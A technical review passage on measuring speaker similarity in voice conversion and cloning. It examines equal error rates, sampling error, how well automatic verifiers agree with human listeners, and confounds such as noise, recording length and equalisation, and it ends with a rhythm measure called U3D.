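In *A Comparative Study of Speech Anonymization Metrics*, Maouche, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) simulated the reverse arrangement, with different-speaker scores in the middle. In their scenario, software converts each of speaker A's recordings to one of two voices at random, and all of speaker B's to a third voice between them. A measure that assumes higher scores mean "same speaker", and averages over all thresholds, gave .81 on a scale where 1 is complete privacy. A measure of overlap between the same-speaker and different-speaker score distributions gave .99 on a scale where 1 is fully separable.

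The same study gives a reason not to put too much weight on these examples. On real speech, the EER and the other two measures agreed closely across 72 combinations of anonymisation method, attacker and scoring method, though the researchers expected disagreements to appear as anonymisation methods became more sophisticated. Their results don't apply directly to ordinary conversion tests, but a plot of both sets of scores is easy to make and would show whether the conversions' scores fall in a narrow band.

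### A fixed verifier and a trained classifier

A two-sided rule can detect differences that the threshold missed, but not those the verifier removed from the audio. Finding those requires examining the recordings themselves.

Statisticians call the general problem two-sample testing: given two samples, decide whether they come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, study a way of doing this with a trained classifier. Applied to converted speech, it would run as follows:

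1. Label the genuine recordings 0 and the conversions 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would produce, which for $n$ test recordings is roughly normal with mean ½ and variance $1/(4n)$.

With 200 test recordings, guessing gives more than 55.8% accuracy only about one time in twenty, so a higher accuracy is reasonable evidence that the two sets differ. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) asked whether this indirect method wastes data in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*. They found that, for two normal distributions that can differ only in their means, the method's power to detect a difference has the best achievable order of magnitude.

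A verifier is also a classifier of sorts, but its developers fixed its parameters before the test and for a different purpose. Its training makes the network's representations of one person's recordings more similar, which teaches it to ignore differences between those recordings. That training doesn't reward it for detecting traces of a vocoder. The classifier in a two-sample test is instead trained to separate the specific conversions being tested from the genuine recordings.

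The discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) does the same job. A GAN trains a generator to produce realistic output and a discriminator to tell that output from real data, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the discriminator as an implicit two-sample test. Many voice-conversion systems already contain one. For example, Tanabu and colleagues generate waveforms with a HiFi-GAN vocoder. *Anonymizing Speech* describes HiFi-GAN as training against three discriminators that process the audio at different time scales and five that detect periodic patterns. These discriminators adapt as the generator improves, whereas the verifier in a similarity test stays fixed.

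Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared methods for telling samples from a normal distribution apart from samples from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test did worst because it compares average ranks, which are the same for both distributions. A small neural network was among the best. The EER also depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss much the same differences.

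A trained classifier can also miss a difference, so its failure doesn't prove equality either. Its chance of finding one depends on how much data it has. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier whose true accuracy is 60% has an 89% chance of showing a significant difference on 200 test recordings. If its true accuracy is 55%, the chance is 41% with 200 recordings and 94% with 1,000. Still, when a classifier trained to find differences finds none, that is much better evidence of similarity than the failure of a verifier that was never trained to find them. Anti-spoofing detectors are classifiers of this kind, and some researchers retrain the verifier itself on converted speech.

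### Sampling error

Suppose a test has $n$ genuine and $n$ converted pairs, all independent, and the two distributions are about equally dense at the threshold. The standard error of the EER is then roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{EER}\,(1-\text{EER})}{2n}}$$

With 100 pairs of each kind and a true EER of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the measured EER will fall between 43% and 57% in 95% of tests. A result of 44% would not be evidence that the system's true EER is below 50%. It takes about 200 pairs of each kind to measure an EER near 50% to within 5 points, and about 4,800 to measure it to within 1 point.

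The formula is only a guide. Simple significance tests don't apply directly to the EER because it combines two error rates, as Bengio and Mariéthoz (2004) point out in *A Statistical Significance Test for Person Authentication*. They adapt one of those tests to produce a confidence interval.

A more serious problem is that the pairs are not independent. A target's unusual voice or poor enrolment recording affects every pair that involves that target. Wu, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Data Dependency on Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, found that this kind of dependence increases the standard error and makes its estimate less stable. They used the bootstrap, which recalculates a result many times on random resamples of the data, and a two-layer version gave more cautious estimates than a one-layer one. In a similarity test, two layers would naturally mean resampling the speakers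 first and then the pairs within each speaker.

The kNN-VC test has 7,800 conversions but only 40 targets, with 195 conversions each. If the conversions were independent, the 37.15% equal error rate would be accurate to within about 0.8 points either way. If the outcomes for one target had a correlation of just 0.05, a figure chosen for illustration, the 7,800 conversions would be equivalent to about 730 independent ones, and the margin would be about 2.5 points. The gap between kNN-VC and YourTTS is well outside that margin, but a gap of one or two points would fall within it.

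Result tables often show small gaps between systems. After training on 200 sentences, Tanabu and colleagues' system with two mixture components had an EER of 27.27%, against 25.88% for LinearVC. One test with 100 pairs of each kind could not produce 27.27%, so these figures are presumably averages over the 30 combinations of source and target. The difference would be about 1.7 standard errors even if all the pairs were independent, which they are not, because they come from six speakers. The paper gives 95% confidence intervals for its listeners' ratings but not for the EERs.

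### Values above 50%

*Predictions of Subjective Ratings and Spoofing Assessments of Voice Conversion Challenge 2020 Submissions* (Das, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2020) reports EERs for every system in that year's competition. It lists 50% as the ideal, but three results were higher. T10 and T22 reached 51% and 52% when source and target spoke the same language, and T07 reached 60.37% when they spoke different languages.

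The organisers give two explanations for an EER above 50%. One is that "data anomalies", which they do not specify, can produce such a value in practice, although in theory an EER lies between 0% and 50%. A higher value means decisions worse than guessing, as if the labels were swapped. The other explanation concerns T10 and T22, whose EERs were slightly above 50%. The organisers expect that the voices these systems produced have slightly "emphasized" speaker characteristics compared with the real targets, as a caricature does.

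Chance is enough to explain the equal error rates of 51% and 52% for T10 and T22. The acceptance rates for the same-language task come in steps of 0.25 percentage points, which implies 400 conversions per system. With 400 genuine pairs as well, the standard error near 50% would be about 1.8 points even if every pair were independent, so both rates are close to what an ideal system would score.

T07's EER of 60.37% is harder to explain by chance, and the caricature explanation doesn't fit it well either. T07's average cosine similarity to the target was .91, lower than T10's .95, yet T10's EER on the same task was 45.55%. The two measures may disagree partly because the EER came from PLDA scores against an average of the target's recordings, while the cosine compared each output with a single recording. An average also favours typical-sounding speech, so a system that always produces the target's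 most typical voice could score higher than the target's own, more varied sentences.

A higher EER is better only up to 50%, so 60.37% is not a better result than 50%, whatever the cause. Anyone who knew that conversions tended to score higher could reverse the decision rule and get an error rate of 39.63%. The total variation distance between the two score distributions is therefore at least .21, the same lower bound as for an EER of 39.63%.

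Averaging EERs calculated separately for each speaker can be misleading. If one target's EER is 40% and another's is 60%, the average is 50%, even though the verifier scores converted and genuine speech differently for both. Averaging avoids the inflation that a pooled threshold can cause, but each speaker's EER is noisier because it is based on fewer pairs. When Carbonneau and colleagues randomly split each speaker's genuine recordings, the EERs varied by chance between speakers, with a standard deviation of 2 or 3 percentage points. A much wider spread in a test of converted speech would mean that the conversion system fails to match some target voices, even if the average is 50%.

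## Comparison with listeners' judgements

Researchers mostly report a similarity EER as a cheap substitute for a listening test. This works only if the systems with high EERs are also the ones whose output listeners think is the target speaker. The Voice Conversion Challenge 2020 organisers could check this because they had both kinds of result for the same systems.

### The 2020 challenge

In the Voice Conversion Challenge 2020 (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020), each team received 70 sentences, about five minutes of speech, from every source and target speaker. In the same-language task, 31 systems converted the speech of four English speakers into the voices of four others. In the cross-language task, 28 systems converted English sentences into the voices of six people whose training recordings were in Finnish, German or Mandarin.

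The organisers took five sentences from every pairing of source and target for the listening test. A listener heard a converted recording and a genuine recording of the target saying different words, then chose one of four answers, from "same speaker, absolutely sure" to "different speaker, absolutely sure". The organisers told listeners to ignore the content and the language. They ran the test twice, with 68 English-speaking and 206 Japanese listeners, and each group gave every system 480 ratings per task. The two runs cost ¥738,128 (about $6,900), which is why the organisers used only five sentences per pairing.

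Das and colleagues calculated the similarity EER of each system with one x-vector verifier and correlated it with the listeners' average ratings:

| Correlation between | English listeners, same language | English listeners, cross-language | Japanese listeners, same language | Japanese listeners, cross-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity EER and rated similarity | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
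| Average cosine similarity and rated similarity | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Similarity EER and rated naturalness | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The first row is strong evidence that the similarity EER could rank the systems of 2020 roughly as listeners did. With 31 systems, the 95% confidence interval around 0.89 runs from about 0.78 to 0.95, so the EER's small lead over the average cosine similarity may be due to chance. Das and colleagues also tried to predict rated similarity better by adding a speech recogniser's word error rate, an automatic estimate of quality and a detector's EER, but only the similarity EER contributed significantly. With the other measures held constant, a ten-point difference in similarity EER went with a difference of about a quarter of a point on the listeners' four-point scale.

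The third row suggests that part of the agreement comes from sound quality. A poor system tends to produce speech that is both unnatural and unlike the target, and Das and colleagues assume that listeners don't judge naturalness and similarity independently.

The wide range of systems also made agreement easier, with similarity EERs from 0% to 52% in the same-language task. Agreement was much weaker among the best systems. Listeners rated eight systems about as close to the target as the target's own recordings, and the similarity EERs of these eight ranged from 37% to 52%. Two other systems, T04 and T30, had EERs of 45% and 46%, higher than those of four of the eight, but were not in that group. T11, a baseline that repeated the best method from 2018, had a similarity EER of 38.5%, slightly above those of T13 and T27, which listeners rated significantly closer to the target.

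The choice of speakers may also have made the listeners' task easier. Zhao and colleagues picked English speakers who differed as much as possible in speaking rate, accent and pitch, so listeners could more easily notice when converted speech still sounded like the source speaker. Scores might agree less well with listeners' judgements if the source and target speakers had similar voices.

### Ranking systems and judging recordings

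Das and colleagues warn that their correlations are for whole systems and don't represent the similarity of individual sentences. Correlations with listeners' ratings can be much lower for individual recordings. In *SVSNet*, Hu, Peng and colleagues trained a network to predict listeners' similarity ratings from the 2018 challenge. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the ratings when they averaged both by system, but 0.57 for individual pairs of recordings.

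An invented example shows how averaging does this. Suppose that a verifier's scores and the listeners' ratings, put on a common scale, each equal the true quality of the conversion system plus a deviation for the individual recording. The verifier's deviations have nothing to do with the listeners'. True quality has a standard deviation of 0.6 across systems, and both kinds of deviation have a standard deviation of 0.8. Across individual recordings, the correlation between scores and ratings is

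$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2+0.8^2}=0.36$$

Averaging 80 recordings per system, as many as listeners heard in the same-language task, cuts the variance of the deviations from 0.64 to 0.008. The correlation becomes

$$\frac{0.36}{0.36+0.008}=0.98$$

This verifier would rank the systems almost perfectly, yet it couldn't tell which of one system's recordings sounded closest to the target.

Some of the disagreement over individual recordings comes from the listeners. In the 2020 test, about six people in each group rated each same-language recording. If the true share of "same speaker" answers is 50%, the share among six people has a standard error of 20 percentage points, so even a perfect predictor of the average listener would agree only moderately with such ratings. *SVSNet+* (2024) reports 5,840 converted recordings with listeners' scores from 2020, which is enough data to check individual recordings,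 but only with that limited precision.

*VoxSim* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares listeners' ratings of pairs of individual recordings from the 2018 challenge with the cosine scores of two verifiers trained only to recognise speakers. The correlation was 0.51 for ECAPA-TDNN and 0.44 for a version that combines it with WavLM, although the second verifier has a lower EER on genuine speech (0.43% against 0.96%).

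### Better verifiers and closer agreement

Two models are too few to show whether accurate verifiers agree less with people. Ahn and colleagues also built VoxSim, a much larger set of ratings. Twelve people gave 69,409 ratings to 41,578 pairs of genuine recordings, on a six-point scale from "definitely different speakers" to "definitely the same speaker". Treated as verifiers, these raters had an average EER of 17.7%. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier tests on similar recordings, in which crowdworkers had an EER of 26.5% and speaker-recognition researchers 15.8%.

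People are much worse than verifiers at telling unfamiliar speakers apart. The most accurate verifiers must be using differences that listeners miss or disregard. This is useful to a bank confirming a caller's identity, but not for predicting how alike two voices sound to people.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, tested this directly at National Taiwan University. They trained verifiers in five model set-ups with seven training objectives each, which gave 35 conditions, and repeated every condition three times. For each verifier they measured two things:

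- its verification EER on VoxCeleb1-O
- its agreement with listeners, which is the rank correlation between its cosine scores and the VoxSim ratings

They used only the 16,905 pairs of different speakers. Including same-speaker pairs would have inflated the agreement, because scoring pairs 1 for "same person" and 0 for "different people" gives a rank correlation of 0.715 with the ratings. The 0.76 that Ahn and colleagues report for ECAPA-TDNN, on a mixture of both kinds of pair, is only slightly higher.

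Across the 35 conditions, the rank correlation between verification EER and agreement with listeners was +0.07, not significantly different from zero. Within individual set-ups it ranged from −0.68 to +0.61, and none of these values was significant either. Agreement depended far more on the training objective. ECAPA-TDNN averaged an EER of 1.47% with each of two objectives, but its agreement with listeners was 0.11 with one and 0.41 with the other.

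AAM-Softmax, the objective with low agreement, is a form of classification. It gives each training speaker a reference direction, then pulls that speaker's recordings towards it and pushes them away from other speakers' directions by a fixed margin. It does not reward the network for placing similar-sounding speakers closer together than very different ones. The other objective, angular prototypical, compares a recording with the average of the same speaker's other recordings and with the averages of other speakers in the batch. Agreement was between 0.08 and 0.30 for the classification objectives and between 0.40 and 0.50 for the two prototypical ones.

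### Effective dimensionality

Chen and colleagues explain these differences by how widely a verifier spreads its speakers. They averaged each of the 1,251 VoxSim speakers' embeddings into one point and found the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. If the embedding has $K$ numbers and $p_i$ is the share of the total variance that lies along direction $i$, the effective dimensionality is

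$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{p_1^2+p_2^2+\dots+p_K^2}$$

$d_{\text{eff}}$ is 1 if the speakers differ along only one direction and $K$ if they vary equally along all $K$ directions. For example, variances of 4, 1 and 1 along three directions are shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The squares of these shares add up to 1/2, and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the reciprocal of that sum, 2. It is less than 3 because the first direction has most of the variance. Across the 35 conditions, $d_{\text{eff}}$ ranged from 18 to 98, and its rank correlation with agreement was −0.95. The fewer directions a verifier used to separate speakers, the more closely its scores followed the listeners' ratings. Chen and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which a few dimensions were enough to describe how similar people find voices.

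That correlation alone doesn't show that lower dimensionality causes better agreement, so they also forced it down. They retrained ECAPA-TDNN with shorter embeddings, which limits the number of directions available. The results for two of the four objectives were:

| Numbers in the embedding | AM-Softmax: verification EER | AM-Softmax: $d_{\text{eff}}$ | AM-Softmax: agreement | Angular prototypical: verification EER | Angular prototypical: $d_{\text{eff}}$ | Angular prototypical: agreement |
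|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 (standard) | 1.6% | 98.3 | 0.08 | 1.5% | 33.0 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 2.7% | 23.9 | 0.25 | 2.2% | 16.0 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 6.6% | 5.4 | 0.50 | 5.5% | 6.6 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 20.5% | 1.5 | 0.74 | 13.6% | 2.1 | 0.67 |

AM-Softmax, another classification objective, agreed least with listeners' judgements at the standard embedding length and most with embeddings of three numbers. At three numbers, its verification EER was 20.5%, close to that of the VoxSim raters. However, training with a third objective collapsed in two of three runs at that length.

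The gain may come partly from differences in speakers' sex. Ahn and colleagues paired recordings at random, so many of the VoxSim pairs presumably combine a man and a woman, whom listeners would rate as very different. An embedding with barely more than one effective dimension could score well by placing voices on a single scale from low to high pitch. Its scores would then broadly match listeners' ratings of random pairs but be little use for comparing a conversion with its target, since the two usually have a similar pitch.

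Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, used ratings of same-sex pairs only, from one Japanese and one English collection. They compared 43 models, most of them general speech models rather than verifiers, and found partial agreement with listeners that varied widely between models. Models with further training in speech recognition agreed less with listeners in their deeper layers, while agreement stayed steady across the layers of a version of WavLM with further training on speakers.

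### Clones in VIPBench

VoxSim and the ratings that Kishi and colleagues used cover genuine speech. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) also covers cloned voices. It contains 9,800 pairs of recordings of 100 American public figures, and 1,290 listeners gave 124,876 judgements of whether both recordings in a pair came from the same speaker. Cartesia Sonic 3, a commercial text-to-speech system, produced the clones and 8,100 "morphs", which blend two people's voices in varying proportions. In 78% of the judgements, the listener had not correctly identified the first speaker.

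| Second recording in the pair | Listeners answering "same speaker" |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| The same speaker in a different recording | 69% |
| A clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| A different speaker, genuine | 26% |
| A clone of a different speaker | 27% |

Listeners judged a clone and the person it copied to be different people in 41% of responses. They also judged two genuine recordings of one person to be from different people 31% of the time, so the 10-point difference is a fairer measure of how far the clones fall short than the 41% alone.

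Verifiers matched the clones to their speakers much more reliably than listeners did. Tang and Groh tested whether a model could separate clones of the reference speaker from clones of someone else, so a low EER is good. The four most accurate verifiers had EERs of 3.0% to 4.6% on this test, compared with 1.5% to 1.9% on genuine recordings.

To see how well models predict listeners, Tang and Groh compared each model's cosine score for a pair with the share of listeners who answered "same". Chance differences between listeners limit how good any prediction can be. They estimated this limit, the noise ceiling, by splitting the listeners at random into halves and correlating the halves' answers. If $r_{\text{half}}$ is that correlation, the reliability of the full group is

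$$\rho=\frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

A perfect model could explain 70.5% of the variance between pairs. The best of eleven models, Resemblyzer, had a correlation of 0.656 with the listeners' judgements, so it explained 43% of the variance, or 61% of what was explainable. It agreed with the majority of listeners on 79% of pairs, while the average listener agreed with the majority of the others on 73%.

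Resemblyzer was the least accurate of the six speaker verifiers on genuine pairs, with a verification EER of 12%, while four of the others were below 2%. In 400 comparisons between different people, Resemblyzer's rank correlation with listeners was 0.54 and that of x-vectors was 0.48, while the four most accurate verifiers had correlations of 0.34 to 0.39. This is the result closest to that of Chen and colleagues, who also found low agreement for AAM-Softmax, the classification objective used to train all four.

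Agreement was weaker for the pairs that matter most to a builder of cloning systems, those of a speaker and that speaker's clone. On the 400 such pairs, the six verifiers' scores had correlations of 0.34 to 0.51 with listeners' judgements, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 on the 900 genuine pairs. Even Resemblyzer explained only about 26% of the variance in listeners' judgements of the clones, less than half of the 58% that was possible given how consistent the listeners were. A verifier can tell good clones from bad only roughly, even when it is good at telling whose voice a clone imitates.

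Tang and Groh also fitted a straight line to genuine pairs only, to predict the share of "same" answers from a model's score, and then applied it to pairs with a clone or a morph. The line was too steep for all eleven models. An increase in score that raised the share of "same" answers by 10 points for genuine pairs raised it by about 8 points for synthetic pairs with Resemblyzer and 6 with x-vectors. The line therefore overstated how often listeners accept synthetic pairs with high scores. However, nine in ten of the synthetic pairs are morphs, which deliberately blend two voices and are harder to judge than ordinary clones, and all the synthetic pairs come from one text-to-speech system. With clones from a second system, the line was again too steep for the six verifiers, but the test had only 60 pairs, and the uncertainty was too great to confirm the result.

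### Whether listeners notice the synthesis

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, separated two of the questions about a cloned voice by putting them to different people. They cloned 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, from two short recordings each. In the first study, 304 listeners heard two recordings with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same" for:

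- 100% of pairs with two genuine recordings of one person
- 83% of pairs with a genuine recording and a clone of the same person
- 11% of pairs with two different people who sounded similar

In the second study, 300 other listeners heard one recording at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the genuine recordings (chance is 50%). Listeners therefore accepted most clones as the right person and had only modest success in detecting that they were AI-generated. Longer recordings made clones easier to recognise. In the first study, longer recordings also made listeners more likely to answer "same" for two recordings of one voice, whether or not one was a clone.

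Listeners answered "same" more often for clones in the 2025 study (83%) than in VIPBench (59%), but they also did so for genuine pairs. The speakers in the 2025 study made all their recordings through one web application, probably in one sitting, while VIPBench takes its genuine recordings from separate interviews and podcasts. Clones received 17% fewer "same" answers than genuine pairs in the 2025 study and 14% fewer in VIPBench. This comparison is rough, since one figure is based on medians and the other on averages, but it suggests that much of the gap between 83% and 59% comes from the recordings and not from better clones.

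In more recent listening tests, people were also poor at noticing synthesis. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners could not reliably tell clones from genuine voices under some conditions and tended to label the clones human. Brief training doesn't seem to help. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, it changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make them better at telling those voices from real ones.

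None of these results shows that a clone accepted as the target also sounds real, or that one that sounds real will be accepted as the target. Tang and Groh point out that a clone can sound entirely human and still not sound like the person it copies. A similarity EER can at best indicate how closely a clone resembles its target, and in 2020 the detectors' EERs were almost uncorrelated with listeners' similarity ratings.

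### Why the correlations differ

The correlations between verifiers and listeners in these studies range from almost nothing to 0.90, mainly because the researchers correlated different things.

| Study | Speech | What the researchers compared | Number compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Converted, 2020 systems | Similarity EER and rated similarity | 31 and 28 systems | 0.89 and 0.90 |
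| Ahn and colleagues | Converted, 2018 systems | Two verifiers' scores and rated similarity | Single pairs | 0.51 and 0.44 |
| Chen and colleagues | Genuine, different speakers | Verification EER and agreement with listeners | 35 training conditions | +0.07 |
| Tang and Groh | Genuine, cloned and morphed | Eleven models' scores and share of "same" answers | 9,800 pairs | 0.23 to 0.66 |

The 0.89 and the +0.07 involve two different EERs. Das and colleagues used one verifier to compare conversion systems, while Chen and colleagues compared verifiers and used no converted speech. A verifier that agrees only moderately with listeners can still rank 31 conversion systems well, as long as some are poor and others nearly perfect.

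Chen and colleagues' result weakens the case for picking a verifier by its verification EER. If a builder replaces an old verifier with one that makes a tenth as many errors on genuine speech, the new similarity EERs may be no closer to what people hear, and might be further away. But the new verifier isn't necessarily worse for this purpose, because ranking strangers by similarity is a different task from judging how close an imitation comes to one particular voice.

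The low correlations reported by Ahn and colleagues and by Tang and Groh are for individual pairs, without the averaging that raises correlations between systems. Averaging can cancel out errors on individual recordings, which helps someone choosing between two conversion systems but not someone who wants to know whether a particular cloned recording would fool a customer's relatives.

The speech in the tests has also changed since 2020, when few systems matched their target speakers and poor similarity was common and easy to measure. According to *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026), some recent text-to-speech systems have similarity scores as high as genuine recordings or higher. At that level, the verifier may not measure whatever differences listeners still hear between a clone and its speaker.

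### Repeating the test on current systems

A repeat of the 2020 test would need a few dozen current conversion systems run on the same source and target speakers, and a listening test that includes genuine pairs as a ceiling. The researchers would need to calculate similarity EERs with several verifiers, including x-vectors, for comparison with 2020, and others trained with different objectives. They would also need to report the correlation among the best systems separately, because a few poor systems can produce a high correlation on their own.

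Comparing good systems would take more recordings, because they are close together in quality. If the standard deviation of true quality across systems in the invented example were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the correlation with 80 recordings per system would fall from 0.98 to 0.56, although the verifier and the listeners would still agree perfectly about true quality. Raising the correlation to 0.9 would take about 580 recordings per system. At the 2020 rate of six ratings per recording, that is nearly 3,500 ratings per system, seven times as many as each group of listeners gave in 2020.

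*TTSDS2* (2025) compares automatic measures with listeners' ratings of 20 text-to-speech systems on four kinds of recording, from clean speech to children's voices. Average similarity scores from two verifiers, x-vectors and RawNet3, had a mean rank correlation of 0.6 with listeners' ratings. This is clearly lower than in 2020, but the results aren't directly comparable because the 2025 systems start from text, the measure is average similarity instead of an EER, and the mean correlation appears to include ratings of quality as well as resemblance.

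*Iterate to Differentiate* (2026) reports a weak correlation between automatic measures and listeners' judgements across recent cloning systems. It attributes this to small fluctuations in the measurements that are enough to change the systems' ranking, which fits the invented example.

Listeners may also fail to notice differences that show up in similarity EER. Mandel and Chazan's conversion system had a better EER than its four rivals at every length of target speech, but they describe its similarity ratings from listeners as only comparable to the rivals'. If that holds for other systems, the verifiers are measuring something real that listeners don't hear or don't count as part of a person's voice.

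Automatic measures can miss differences in accent that listeners hear. Listeners in the 2025 clone study named accent as one of their main clues to identity. In *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, listeners from the regions concerned marked the parts of words where a synthetic voice's accent differed from the original speaker's, and seven automatic distance measures had only a limited correlation with those marks. A new listening test would therefore need a separate question about accent, to show whether a clone's lower rating came from its accent or its timbre.

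## Experiments that alter genuine recordings or change the verifier

If a conversion system has a similarity EER of 35%, the gap from 50% may have little to do with the voice. Converted and genuine recordings can also differ in length, background noise and tonal balance, all of which may affect a verifier's score. Carbonneau and colleagues measured these effects by extending their check on genuine speech, in which random halves of one speaker's recordings gave an EER of about 50%. Every comparison was between recordings of the same person, so the correct EER was 50% and any lower value was a measurement error.

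### Length, noise and equalisation

For each of their seven verifiers, the researchers recalculated the EER after introducing one of three differences between the two groups:

- **Length.** One group held the speaker's shorter recordings and the other held the longer ones.
- **Noise.** They added white noise to the recordings and compared them with the clean versions. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels (dB), the speech is 10,000 times as powerful as the noise. At 20 dB it is 100 times as powerful, and at 0 dB the two are equal.
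- **Equalisation.** An emphasis filter replaced each audio sample $x_n$ with $x_n-0.97\,x_{n-1}$. This cuts the lowest frequencies by about 30 dB and raises the highest by about 6 dB, so the voice sounds thin. A de-emphasis filter does the reverse and makes it sound muffled. Neither changes whose voice a person hears.

| Difference between the groups | ECAPA-TDNN | x-vectors | Resemblyzer | Range over seven verifiers |
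|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random halves) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50–51% |
| Short against long | 34% | 30% | 34% | 30–39% |
| Noise at 40 dB | 47% | 45% | 42% | 42–48% |
| Noise at 20 dB | 34% | 21% | 15% | 15–38% |
| Noise at 0 dB | 5% | 1% | 1% | 1–10% |
| Emphasis | 47% | 47% | 7% | 7–48% |
| De-emphasis | 38% | 28% | 1% | 1–44% |

If the scores are normally distributed, the equal error rates of 30–39% for length correspond to a gap of 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations between the mean scores. The 37.15% for kNN-VC is also within the 30–39% range. Length probably did little to lower that figure, because each of the 40 speakers was both source and target, so the conversions should have been about as long as the genuine recordings on average. Length is more likely to affect the results for text-to-speech systems, because they set their own timing.

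Resemblyzer agreed with listeners better than any other model in VIPBench, yet a filter that leaves the speaker recognisable lowered its EER from 50% to 1%. A verifier that agrees well with listeners on one set of recordings can still be affected by changes in sound quality.

### Noisier, cleaner and shorter output

If a system copied the target's voice perfectly but left noise in the output at 20 dB, its similarity EER would be between 15% and 38%, depending on the verifier. A reader would conclude that the system had failed to copy the voice.

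Cleaner output can lower the EER too. People who clone their own voices often record themselves on ordinary equipment, and the cloned speech may be less noisy than the recordings they supplied. Carbonneau and colleagues note that several entrants to the 2023 Blizzard Challenge, a speech-synthesis competition, produced better sound than their training recordings. If the target's genuine recordings are noisy, they share that noise with the enrolment recording, while a cleaner clone does not. A verifier could then separate genuine from cloned speech by noise alone, and a system that reproduced the effects of the target's cheap microphone might get a higher EER than one that removed them.

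If the output is much shorter than the genuine recordings, even a perfect clone's equal error rate could fall to between 30% and 39%. With text-to-speech, a researcher can avoid this by generating the sentences spoken in the genuine recordings, except any that the system trained on. Voice conversion usually keeps the timing of the source, so a researcher can choose source recordings of suitable length.

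For noise, the researchers recommend measuring the signal-to-noise ratio of both groups before interpreting the result. For tonal balance, they correct the synthetic recordings. If $S_{\text{gen}}(f)$ is the average power of the genuine recordings at frequency $f$ and $S_{\text{syn}}(f)$ that of the synthetic ones, the correction has a gain $G(f)$ given by

$$|G(f)|^2=\frac{S_{\text{gen}}(f)}{S_{\text{syn}}(f)}$$

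Filtering the recordings with a 16-band equaliser brought the equal error rate of six of the seven verifiers back to 49% or 50%. The seventh, which combines the large version of WavLM with ECAPA-TDNN, reached only 44% or 45%.

The correction could hide timbre errors, a risk this experiment could not reveal because both groups came from the same speaker. A person's average spectrum depends on the vocal tract as well as the microphone, so if a system made every target sound too bright, the equaliser would hide part of that error. Reporting the EER before and after the correction would show how much of a gap is due to tonal balance, but not whether the voice or the recording caused it.

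### What the embeddings leave out

The same study contains the prediction test described earlier. The researchers trained a simple linear model on recordings of 1,214 speakers to predict 11 measurable features of each recording from its embedding. They judged the predictions by the coefficient of determination,

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value for recording $i$, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average. A perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

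The embeddings predicted average pitch and voice quality well, but they were poor at predicting speaking rate, segment length and variation in pitch and loudness. A more flexible model did about as well as the linear one, which suggests that the information about these features was mostly missing from the embeddings and not just hard to extract. The embeddings also carried some information about file length, which fits the result for short and long recordings. X-vectors retained a wider range of features than the newer verifiers, including more about the dynamics of speech, although they are worse at telling speakers apart.

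A cosine score depends only on the two embeddings, so features that the embeddings don't capture cannot affect it. A system could therefore produce speech that is too fast, pauses in the wrong places and flattens the target's intonation, and still have a similarity EER of 50%.

Voice conversion is especially prone to timing errors. According to *Rhythm Controllable and Efficient Zero-Shot Voice Conversion via Shortcut Flow Matching* (2025), its baseline systems keep the durations of the source speech and so can't take on the target's rhythm. *FabasedVC* (2025) presents a system that predicts new durations. Switching off the predictor leaves the source's timing in place, which can make the result sound less like the target.

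Speech can also get a high similarity score when its words are badly garbled. In Selitskiy and Millard's tests, kNN-VC and a related method, kDOT, had the highest similarity to the target, but their word error rates with a speech recogniser were 50% and 48%. FreeVC had a much lower similarity score and a word error rate of 24%.

### Measuring rhythm with U3D

Carbonneau and colleagues propose a separate measure of rhythm, called Unit Duration Distribution Distance (U3D). It compares how long a speaker's sounds and pauses last in genuine and synthetic speech, and it needs no transcript:

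1. Take the speech units that HuBERT assigns to short stretches of audio, and cluster them into groups that behave roughly like classes of speech sound, such as vowels, stops and silences.
2. Divide each recording into segments that belong to one group, and record how long each segment lasts. This gives a distribution of durations for each group.
3. For each group, calculate the Wasserstein distance between the genuine and the synthetic distributions, then report the distances separately or average them.

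The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which durations would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. For two lists of equal length, it is the average absolute difference between corresponding values after sorting both lists. Suppose a speaker's vowels last 40, 80 and 120 milliseconds and the clone's all last 80. The average durations are the same, but the Wasserstein distance is (40 + 0 + 40)/3, or about 27 milliseconds.

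The researchers prefer distributions to speaking rate because two people can produce the same number of syllables per minute and still differ in how long they hold their vowels. To check that U3D detects such differences, they compared halves of one speaker's recordings, speakers with similar syllable rates, and speakers paired at random. The third column shows the average of their published distances for the five groups other than silence.

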